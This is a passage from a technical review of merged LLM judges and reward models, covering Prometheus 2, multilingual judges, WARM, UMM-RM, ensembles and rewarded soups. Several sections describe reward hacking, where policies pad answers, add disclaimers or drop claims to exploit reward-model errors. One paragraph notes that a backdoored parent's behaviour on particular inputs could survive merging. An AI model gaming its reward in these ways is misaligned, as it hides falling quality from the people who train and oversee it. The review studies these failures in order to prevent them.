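The researchers ruled out the rival explanation that merging helps only by cancelling random differences between training runs. They merged two grading judges trained with different random seeds, then did the same with two pair judges. Mean grading correlation fell from 0.539 for one judge to 0.517 for the merge, and accuracy on pairs fell from 72.6% to 72.2%. Since merging two judges of the same kind didn't help, the benefit must come from combining different kinds.

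That experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that fine-tuning may have pushed each judge too far from the original model and averaging partly undoes the damage. Two judges trained on the same data would share most of the harmful change, so averaging would keep it, whereas two different judges would share less of it. The Mixtral scores on MT-Bench's pairs fit this account. Prompting the original model gives 71.4%. Training on pairs lowers that to 66.3%, training on grades lowers it to 53.1%, and merging the two judges brings it back to 72.0%.

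Undoing damage can't be the whole explanation, because on the other tests the merge scores well above the original model and above most of the alternatives. Averaging one trained judge with the model it started from would test the explanation directly. When Su and colleagues did something similar with their image reward model, it got worse at predicting preferences, but its reward head no longer matched the layers below it. A generative judge has no reward head, so it wouldn't have that problem.

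### How good the merged judge was

On FLASK, the correlation with human grades was 0.545 for the smaller merged judge and 0.555 for the larger one. It was 0.679 for GPT-4 and 0.573 for Claude 3 Opus. Among earlier open judges, it was 0.473 for Auto-J and 0.449 for the first Prometheus model. The merged judges closed nearly half the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4, and the much larger one was barely better than the smaller.

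These correlations depend on giving the judge a reference answer. Without one, they drop to 0.425 and 0.411, while GPT-4's drops only to 0.616. The untrained Mixtral model gets 0.377 without a reference answer, so the larger merged judge has little advantage over simple prompting in that setting. The merged judge probably relies on reference answers because both parent models had them in all their training data.

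The pair tests don't use reference answers. The table compares the merged judges with two reward models trained only to score or rank answers.

| Accuracy on pairs (%) | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4 billion weights) | 84.6 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| UltraRM (13 billion weights) | 83.7 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| Merged judge, Mistral-7B | 74.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Merged judge, Mixtral-8x7B | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
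| GPT-4 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

On HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the smaller merged judge trails PairRM, a reward model with less than a tenth as many weights. PairRM had an advantage there because its training data resembled the test, though Kim and colleagues don't mention one for UltraRM. But both merged judges lead by more than ten points on MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval, so a developer's choice between a merged judge and a conventional reward model could depend on the benchmark.

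The merged judge is fairly consistent across its two formats. Kim and colleagues had it grade the two answers in each Auto-J Eval pair separately, and counted it as correct if the better answer got the higher grade. The smaller judge's accuracy fell from 75.1% when comparing the answers directly to 68.1% when grading them separately, while GPT-4's fell from 83.1% to 54.3%. Some drop is inevitable because there are only five grades, so two answers often tie, and a tie counts as an error.

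### One judge for six languages

The same question comes up when the judges differ in language instead of format. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained six grading judges, one each for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers of the Feedback Collection into each language, while the rubric, the reference answer and the judge's feedback stayed in English. Each judge was a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned on 100,000 translated examples.

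The test set has 500 questions written by people. For each one, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to earn a particular grade, and human reviewers checked that it did. The score is a weighted kappa, which measures how much two sets of grades agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Judge (weighted kappa) | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu | Mean |
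|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judge for each language | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Joint training on all six | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Bengali judge used for every language | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

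Doddapaneni and colleagues gave all the methods the same total computing time, and both merges beat joint training on average. Joint training beats both merges in Telugu, by 0.04, and beats TIES in Bengali. The separate judges remain ahead in Bengali and Telugu, two of the languages with less text available for training.

The last row makes the merges look less impressive. A judge trained only on Bengali averages 0.71 over all six languages, within 0.01 of the merges. The merges' best result, 0.77 in French, is also what the Hindi judge and the Urdu judge each score in French on their own. Grading evidently carries over between these languages without any merging. (It carries over much less well from English. A judge trained on the original English data averages 0.50, and scores only 0.08 in Hindi.)

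Merging matters more when skill in one language doesn't carry over to another. The five judges that were not trained on Telugu score between 0.56 and 0.62 in it, and the Telugu judge scores 0.69. An equal average gives the Telugu judge only a sixth of the weight, and the merged judge scores 0.64. Merging weakened the skill that only one parent had, the same dilution that Yuan and colleagues described in merged agents. Doddapaneni and colleagues note that they did not try giving some languages more weight than others. The first thing to try would be giving Telugu a larger share, though the merged judge would then do somewhat worse in the other five languages.

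Telugu was also a poor test case because Llama's tokenizer breaks Telugu text into so many tokens that about 20% of the examples exceeded the maximum training length. This made the Telugu judge a weaker parent than it might have been.

The separate judges' grades were also compared with those of native speakers. Their correlations with the human grades were 0.74 for Telugu and 0.78 for Urdu, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for GPT-4o. For Hindi, GPT-4o's correlation was higher, at 0.61 against 0.53. There is no comparable result for the merged judges, so the evidence for them comes from tests on answers that GPT-4o wrote to specification.

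### What these merges save

Every parent model in both studies was trained on labelled judgements, 300,000 for Prometheus 2 and 600,000 for the multilingual judges. Joint training would have used the same judgements, so merging did not replace any of this data in either study.

The data was cheap to produce because AI models wrote nearly all of it. The labels in the Preference Collection added no cost once the grades existed, and the translated examples kept their original grades.

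Merging can save developers some retraining. To add a seventh language to a jointly trained judge, a developer would normally train again on all seven datasets, or risk losing some of the judge's ability in the original six languages. With merging, she would train one new judge and average again. Kim and colleagues suggest doing the same for formats that their judge can't handle, such as grades from 1 to 10, a ranking of five answers or a checklist. But they tried only two formats, and the Telugu result suggests that each additional parent would weaken whatever abilities the others don't share.

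### Is joint training really worse?

It is surprising that merging beats joint training, since joint training can adjust every weight using both datasets. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) compares the two methods mathematically for a judge that grades answers and another that chooses between them. It treats merging as a special case of joint training in which the two tasks' losses have the same curvature, meaning that they rise equally fast as the weights move away from their best values.

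An example with a single weight w shows why curvature matters. Suppose the grading loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the pair loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Merging averages these two values to get w = 0.5, which also minimizes the sum of the losses, so merging and joint training agree. If the pair loss is nine times as steep, 4.5(w − 1)², merging still gives w = 0.5, where the losses add up to 1.25, but joint training would give w = 0.9, where they add up to only 0.45. Merging does worse here because a plain average ignores how steeply each loss rises away from its minimum, which joint training takes into account.

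On this analysis, a joint run that finds its optimum has a combined training loss at least as low as a merge's. Merging can do better only on new data, or when the joint run misses its optimum. The same paper attributes merging's possible advantage to a variance term, which arises because each judge learns from a finite sample.

The joint training run in the multilingual experiment seems to have gone badly. The jointly trained judge scored 0.70 in German after training on 100,000 German examples and 500,000 others. With more relevant data, it should have done at least as well as the judge trained only on Bengali, which scored 0.76 in German.

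Repetition may be the cause. The six datasets are translations of the same 100,000 examples, with identical English feedback. Each separate judge went through its data three times. If the joint run did too, as the equal computing time suggests, it trained on every piece of feedback 18 times and could have memorised much of it. Prometheus 2 had a milder version of the problem. Each answer appears once in the grading data and in four of the pairs, so the joint judge trained on it five times and the grading judge once. Joint training also did worst on grading.

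This would be easy to check in the multilingual case. A developer could use a different sixth of the questions for each language in the joint run, which would remove the repetition and cut translation costs by five sixths. If the resulting judge performed as well as the merged ones, there would be little reason to train six separate judges.

Work on other kinds of model doesn't settle whether merging or joint training is better. McClendon found no significant difference between his merged and jointly trained agents. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), about a company's general-purpose language model, reports a case where joint training did badly. Reinforcement learning on two kinds of task together raised instruction following from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a third reward, for general quality, restored function calling but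 lowered instruction following to 0.687. One joint recipe was competitive but took 1.7 times the training budget. The developers instead trained one expert for each reward and merged them.

In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), joint training on the combined data of four specialists, only 5,544 rows, far outperformed a plain average of the models. The model is an encoder that picks one of several options, and the gap was 65 points with one of the two random seeds. The paper also suggests running all the parents and averaging their output probabilities. If this ensemble does well and the merged model does badly, the parents have the knowledge and merging has lost it. Neither of the two studies of merged judges made that comparison. For Telugu, it would show whether the other five judges outvote the Telugu one or whether its skill is lost in merging.

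### Judges since Prometheus 2

Several prominent later judges use training instead of merging. One is *CompassJudger-2*, which, like Prometheus 2, is meant to be a single judge for many kinds of verdict. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe no weight merging. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on one large mixture of public judgements, preference data with newly written explanations, synthetic comparisons and general instructions. To improve the explanations, they had a larger model write eight judgements for each example and discarded those with the wrong verdict. They also added a loss term that pushes the probability of the right verdict well above that of the wrong one.

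Their 7-billion-weight judge averages 72.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the untrained model and 71.9% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger general model. So joint training on a mixture can work very well if the developers are careful enough with the data. The jointly trained judges in the two merging studies were simple baselines, so a merge that beats them might not beat a recipe like this one. The results can't be compared directly because the base models and tests are different.

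*M-Prometheus* (2025) trains new judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on multilingual data and reports that they outperform open judges, including Prometheus 2 and the multilingual judges of Doddapaneni and colleagues. Its judges started from Qwen2.5, so the newer base model may account for part of the improvement.

Merging a judge with a chat model could also restore skills that training to judge can spoil. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 73.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while RISE-Judge, a judge from the same model family, scores 44.2. When Xu and colleagues used merging to restore skills in vision-language models, it worked best for instruction following. CompassJudger-2 scores 74.5 on IFEval without merging, because its training mixture includes general instructions. But when Zhang and colleagues removed those instructions, judging accuracy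 barely changed. Restoring lost chat skills by merging may therefore do little for the verdicts, though it would help a judge that also has to follow unusual rubrics or suggest improvements.

A reasoning model looks more promising to merge with a judge. *RM-R1* hints at what such a merge might gain, since it builds judges of matching sizes from reasoning models and instruction-tuned models. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects content errors despite changes in style, and RMB covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness.

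| Size and starting point | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 72.4 | 55.1 |
| 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| 14 billion, reasoning | 81.5 | 68.5 |
| 32 billion, instruction-tuned | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| 32 billion, reasoning | 83.9 | 69.8 |

At every size, the judge that started from a reasoning model is better on RM-Bench and worse on RMB. The 14-billion-weight judges descend from Qwen2.5-14B and the 32-billion-weight judges from Qwen2.5-32B, so a developer could average the pair at either size and see whether the result keeps both strengths. Like the parents of Prometheus 2, each judge in a pair does something better than the other. The main risk is that both judges were trained with reinforcement learning, and such models have sometimes merged badly.

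## Averaging several reward models and training a policy on the result

Most of the experiments described so far test a judge on fixed pairs of answers or have it pick from a handful of samples. Training a policy is a harder test because the policy's answers change in response to the scores. Researchers who have trained policies on merged judges all seem to have averaged reward models, or parts of one reward model, that had already learned from preference data. These merges are meant to make a reward model harder to exploit, and they add no knowledge of a new subject.

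### Why a good test score is not enough

If a reward model favours long answers, a policy can hack it by padding every answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats overoptimisation as one measurable form of reward hacking, in which quality, as judged by a stronger evaluator, falls. Researchers look for it by scoring the policy's answers with both the reward model that trains the policy and a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. Both scores usually rise early in training. If the training reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in its reward model.

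Accuracy on a fixed test set can miss these errors. Suppose a reward model ranks answers well but adds 3 points to any answer that ends with a certain disclaimer, and one test pair in 1,000 contains that disclaimer. The error can lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if a policy happens to produce the disclaimer during training, it gets a higher reward and produces the disclaimer more often, until every answer ends with it.

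Reward models with nearly identical test scores can also lead to quite different policies. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their highest-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. The disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

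### Ensembles of separate reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can run several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three rules for combining them: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers that the reward models disagree about. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when one of five reward models overrates answer B.

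| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The mean still puts B first, while the two conservative rules put A first.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion weights. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores eventually led to overoptimisation, but the more conservative ways of combining them did not.

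The ensembles worked less well with reinforcement learning. Their conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, whereas Coste and colleagues' labels came from another reward model, with random errors added. They also compared fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model, with pretraining ensembles, whose members don't. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with a single large reward model beat the untrained policy 85.3% of the time, according to a bigger reward model. A fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3% and a pretraining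 ensemble to 90%. During reinforcement learning, single reward models were hacked most often, and pretraining ensembles least often.

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute, and pretraining ensembles also require pretraining a language model five times, which few developers could afford at current model sizes. The reward models can also have different zero points, so the lowest of five scores may come from a model that scores low in general. To counter this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

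Averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores leaves only one model to run. But the models must all be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so this method can't use the diversity between separately pretrained models, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### WARM: one reward model from several training runs

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced weight averaging for reward models in *WARM*. They use a small language model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They first train only a reward head on top of it, leaving the layers underneath unchanged, and then start every later run with this head. This keeps the runs' weights close enough that their average still works.

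Ramé and colleagues then train ten reward models on the same preference data. The runs differ in the order of the preference pairs, the learning rate, the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the checkpoint of the summarisation training they start from. The researchers rank the ten by accuracy on summaries written by other models, and average the weights of the best two, six or ten. Averaging checkpoints from a single run would have taken less compute, but it improved accuracy less.

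#### Why averaging might remove memorised errors

To a first approximation, averaging the weights of similar networks gives the same scores as averaging their outputs. Ramé and colleagues found the two methods very close, and both slightly more accurate than the individual reward models. For the pairs of reward models they plotted, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

Their argument for preferring weight averaging concerns the small remaining difference between it and averaging scores. In a simplified network, each training run learns to detect some features of an answer and misses others. Feature j has probability p_j of being learned, and the reward head uses it only in the runs that learned it. Averaging the scores of many runs gives feature j a strength of p_j. Averaging the weights shrinks both the layer that detects the feature and the head that uses it to p_j of their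 full strength, so the feature counts with strength p_j².

A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength whether we average the scores or the weights. A feature that a run learned by memorising a wrong label is rare among the runs, and squaring its frequency makes it much weaker. In the table above, the flawed reward model gave answer B an extra 3.5 points. Averaging the five scores keeps a fifth of that error, or 0.7 points, so B gets 1.2 and beats A's 1.0. Averaging the weights would keep only a twenty-fifth, or 0.14 points, so B would get 0.64 and lose to A.

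The same squaring also weakens correct features that only some runs learn. If four of the five runs learn to detect a subtle factual error, averaging the scores keeps 80% of that skill and averaging the weights keeps 64%. The derivation assumes features are independent and that a run learns each one fully or not at all, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

#### Tests with corrupted labels

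To test the idea, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a merged model, which averages weights, with an ensemble, which averages scores, on four sets of pairs. The results were as predicted. On the training pairs with swapped labels, the merged model agreed with the wrong label less often than the ensemble did, so it had memorised less. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries from other models.

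Averaging two models removed only a small part of the memorisation, though. For the pair of reward models in the main comparison, agreement with the swapped labels stayed between about 45% and 49%, whichever method combined them. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so a model that had ignored the swaps would have agreed with only about 23% of them. The gain on summaries from other models was again less than a point.

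Random swaps are also the easiest kind of error for averaging to remove. Ramé and colleagues mention that tired human annotators may fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. Every run can learn the pattern in these errors, so their p_j is close to 1 and averaging does not remove them.

#### Reinforcement learning on the average

Small differences in accuracy between reward models led to large differences between the policies trained on them. Ramé and colleagues trained policies to summarise posts and tracked their quality with a larger reward model from a separate pretraining run. Quality rose at first and eventually collapsed with every reward model. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, and averaging six also raised the peak. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak any higher, perhaps because the last four were less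 accurate.

The policy trained on the average of six reward models beat the starting policy 99.8% of the time. It also won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on the best single reward model. Each policy was taken from around the point where it performed well, which was 3,500 steps for the first and 3,000 for the second. The averaged reward model also worked best with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because the policy could move further before it began to exploit the reward model's errors.

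PaLM-L, an AI model, both produced the preference labels and judged these comparisons. The win rates therefore show that the merge captured PaLM-L's preferences better than a single reward model did, but not how much people would prefer the resulting summaries.

The comparison with ensembles is also incomplete. Ramé and colleagues trained policies on ensembles of only two reward models because larger ensembles required too much compute. An average of two models beat an ensemble of the same two, but the researchers did not compare an average of six with an ensemble of six. The results support weight averaging as a low-compute way to improve on a single reward model, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace a full ensemble. An ensemble can also reveal disagreement between its members, which a merged model's single score cannot.

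### UMM-RM: splitting one reward model and merging it again

WARM needs several complete training runs, whereas *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) gets its variety within a single run. It copies each of a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight "experts" per layer. One expert processes every token and always has weight α. For each token, a small router network selects two, four or six of the others and divides the remaining weight, 1 − α, among them.

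After training this enlarged model on preference data, Fu and Xue merge the experts at each layer:

θ_merge = α θ_shared + Σ ḡ_e θ_e.

Here ḡ_e is the average weight that expert e receives, estimated from a small set of calibration examples, and the weights add up to 1. The result is an ordinary reward model of the original size. The experts begin as copies of the same layer, so their parameters should be aligned well enough to average.

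The table gives accuracy on preference pairs for reward models built from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The first two columns show results on Anthropic's tests of harmlessness and helpfulness. WebGPT contains comparisons of answers to questions.

| Reward model (% correct) | Harmless | Helpful | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 51.2 | 44.6 | 52.2 |
| Four reward models, mean score | 57.1 | 55.0 | 51.4 |
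| Four reward models, lowest score | 55.4 | 54.8 | 60.6 |
| Four reward models, variance penalty | 58.0 | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| Experts before merging, six active | 57.4 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| Experts after merging, six active | 58.4 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The merged experts score highest in every column, but the baseline is very weak. The ordinary reward model does worse than chance on helpfulness. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scores 38.6% on harmlessness, which is also below chance. Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest reward models averaged 66.7% on helpfulness data from the same Anthropic collection, with a fifth as many weights as TinyLlama. Training probably went badly for Fu and Xue's ordinary reward model, and part of the 13-point gain may come from correcting that.

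The merged experts' lead over the ensembles is also small. Each Anthropic test has 500 pairs, and the best ensemble on helpfulness is only 13 pairs behind, a gap that could be due to chance.

Fu and Xue then trained policies for 3,000 steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With the ordinary TinyLlama reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged experts, it kept improving for most of the run and fell slightly at the end. Merges trained with four or six active experts also did better than a WARM average, though that average combined only three reward models. Of the four values tried for the shared expert's weight, 0.5 gave the highest gold score and 0.9 the lowest, probably because at 0.9 the other experts contribute almost nothing.

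The next table shows how the policy trained on the merged experts, with six active, compared with others when GPT-4.1 nano judged their answers.

| Opponent | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on an ordinary reward model | 36.4 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 39.9 | 27.8 |
| Policy trained on the mean of four | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
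| Policy trained on the lowest of four | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Policy trained with the variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

The second row matters most for a developer. The merged reward model mostly prevented a collapse, but after 3,000 steps of training, the policy was only slightly better than the model it started from.

Fu and Xue also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which makes reward hacking more likely. Coste and colleagues found that even a small penalty helped their ensembles a great deal. Fu and Xue didn't test whether restoring the penalty would shrink the merged model's advantage or let the policy improve more, though either might happen.

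### Mixing preferences that already exist

WARM averages reward models trained on the same labels. A developer can also average reward models trained on different preferences, such as one for completeness and one for factual accuracy, to get a compromise between them.

For a simple scorer, it is easy to work out what such an average contains. Suppose every reward model computes the same list of features φ(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, and reward model i multiplies them by its own weights wᵢ. Its score is rᵢ = wᵢ · φ. If the coefficients λᵢ are positive and add up to 1, the merged model's score is

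(Σ λᵢ wᵢ) · φ = Σ λᵢ (wᵢ · φ) = Σ λᵢ rᵢ.

Averaging the weights is then exactly the same as averaging the scores. If the merged model scores answer A above answer B, the weighted sum of the differences rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) is positive. At least one of these differences is therefore positive, so at least one parent also scores A above B.

It can still choose an answer that no parent would have chosen.

| Answer | Completeness score | Accuracy score | Equal average |
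|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, with several errors | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B: brief and correct | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C: fairly thorough, nearly correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average ranks C first, although neither parent does. It ranks C above A because of the accuracy model and above B because of the completeness model. But if neither parent's score depends on politeness, no choice of λ will produce a merged model whose score does.

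Real reward models are not linear, and their features change when the layers are averaged, so the result holds only approximately. It also applies only to averages. Task arithmetic with large coefficients can give a feature a weight outside the range of the parents' weights. Suppose two reward models start from a common model that gives length a weight of 1.0, and training lowers this to 0.4 in each. Adding both changes at full strength gives 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the merged model rewards shorter answers even though both parents reward longer ones.

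#### Averaging the policies instead

A developer who wants a compromise between two reward models can combine them and train one policy on the result, or train one policy on each and average the policies. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed the second approach a year before WARM. To offer users eleven balances between the two rewards, the first approach needs eleven rounds of reinforcement learning, while the second needs two. With the second approach, the developer then chooses the mixing weight λ for each user by testing averages on sample prompts, without further training.

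In their text experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B policies on pairs of public reward models. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. Averaging the two policies gave better trade-offs than a straight line between their scores, so an equal average scored at least halfway between the two policies on both rewards.

They compared the full range of trade-offs the averaged policies achieved with that of policies trained directly on mixed rewards, using a measure on which lower is better. On news, the averaged policies scored 0.367 and the directly trained ones 0.340. On Reddit posts, the averaged policies did slightly better, scoring 1.176 to the directly trained policies' 1.186. Averaging came close to direct training on both tasks while using much less compute.

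Their mathematical guarantee has the same limit as the linear scorer. It holds when the averaged policies already cover the best possible trade-offs and the user wants a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. It does not extend to a user who cares about something that none of the reward models measures.

Later work on policies supports averaging mainly because it takes little compute. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares three ways to combine skills learned by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It finds that merging takes almost no extra compute if the specialist policies already exist. Training one policy on all the rewards avoids the need for specialists but depends on the mixture of data. Having the specialists teach a single student preserves their skills well but takes the most compute. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that merging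 often underperforms. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* found its coefficients by searching over many merged checkpoints, so a developer may not be able to set λ directly from the balance she wants.

### Faults that a merge inherits

The linear argument also explains why averaging can't correct a mistake that all the parents make. If every parent scores a padded answer above a concise one, every average of them does too. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a length bias if each reward model relied on length.

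Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared mistakes, even in ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more text from the posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a summary that makes few claims is less likely to contain an error.

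In each case the members of the ensemble agreed, so the variance penalty had little effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way. Merged reward models have even less protection against this, because the models being merged share a pretrained model and are more alike. A developer therefore needs to track simple statistics such as length and format during training, and to read samples of the policy's answers.

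A merged model can also inherit faults from a single parent. If a public model behaves unsafely, or someone has tampered with it so that it behaves differently on particular inputs, averaging it into a reward model may weaken the fault without removing it. In the simplified network described earlier, a feature found in only one of ten equally weighted parents keeps 1% of its strength, but a feature found in only one of two keeps 25%. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to contain the inputs that reveal such a fault, so it is sensible to run safety tests on each parent and repeat them on the merged model.

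### No policy trained on a merge with a subject expert

No published study appears to train a policy on a reward model merged with a subject expert or a vision model. Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both stopped at best-of-N. The nearest work may be *GTR-Turbo* (2025), which uses a merged checkpoint as a teacher for a vision-language agent, but that checkpoint is not a merged reward model.

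Best-of-N puts far less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point by comparing the probabilities that the original and changed policies give to the same answers. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for Lin and colleagues' 16 samples and 1.2 for Li and colleagues' eight. In the WARM experiments with clean labels, reinforcement learning took policies to values in the hundreds. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two methods change a policy in different ways, but the gap is very large. With 16 samples, the reward model only chooses among answers that the original policy was already fairly likely to write.

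A policy could also exploit weaknesses in a reward model merged with an expert. If part of the mathematics merge's gain comes from favouring textbook style, a policy could learn to write wrong solutions in that style. If the image judges succeed partly by preferring answers that make fewer claims, a policy could learn to say almost nothing about a picture, much as the policies trained for factual accuracy dropped numbers from their summaries. The WARM results are weak evidence that these merges would resist such exploitation, because WARM averaged reward models that had all learned the same task. A subject expert has never learned to score answers, and its contribution isn't a random error that averaging would cancel.

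Mathematics would be a good place to start, because a program can check the final answers. A researcher could train one policy on the original reward model and another on the merged one, with the same prompts and settings, and track how many problems each policy solves. If the merged model's scores kept rising while the number of correct solutions fell, the policy would be hacking the merged model, and the researcher could detect this without a gold reward model.

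## Reward signals from models never trained on preferences

Every merged judge described so far had at least one parent model that was already trained to rank answers. A merge of an ordinary chat model and a mathematics model, for example, has no such parent and no reward head.

A developer can still get a score from such a model in two ways. The output layer gives each token a probability, so she can use the probability of the whole answer as its score. She can also prompt the model to judge the answer, for example by asking "Is the answer correct?" and using the probability of "Yes". Either method produces a score with any language model, merged or not, but the score may have little to do with the answer's quality.

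### The probability of an answer as its reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model already contains a reward model. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of from comparisons. (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this idea to fine-tune language models.) For one version of the problem, they prove that ordinary next-token training already finds a solution. The reward for each token is

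r(s_t, a_t) = α log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}).

Here s_t is the text so far, a_t is the next token, π is the model's probability, α is a fixed scale and V is a value computed from the output layer's raw numbers. When we add up the rewards over an answer, each V cancels against the next one, and only the V of the prompt remains. The reward for answer y to prompt x is therefore

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x).

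V(x) is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so under this derivation the better answer is the one the model was more likely to write.

The rule tends to favor shorter answers because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With α = 1 and V(x) left out, an answer of 20 tokens with probability 0.7 each scores −7.1, and an answer of 40 tokens with probability 0.8 each scores −8.9. The shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. The rule can also score a popular misconception above the truth, because the misconception can be more probable.

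The paper bounds how far the model's preferences can be from those of an ideal expert who wrote the training text. The bound is αHε/2, where H is the answer's length in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token. For a 500-token answer with α = 1 and ε as small as 0.01, the bound is 2.5. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length.

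The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with prompting the same model to judge and with conventionally trained reward models.

| Judge (% correct on RM-Bench) | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's Llama-based reward model (8 billion weights) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
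| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Prompted: probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Prompted: choice between two answers | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Probability of the answer | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |

(The averages match the benchmark's three difficulty levels. For the last three rows, the mean of the four subjects would be 60.5, 59.2 and 71.5, a mismatch that the paper doesn't explain.)

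The answer's probability does as well as the best trained reward model in the table, but only because it leads Skywork's model by 15 points in chat. It trails that model in mathematics, code and safety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model, and developers commonly tune such models as policies on preference data, so some of the success in chat may come from preferences it learned that way. Testing a purely pretrained model would settle this.

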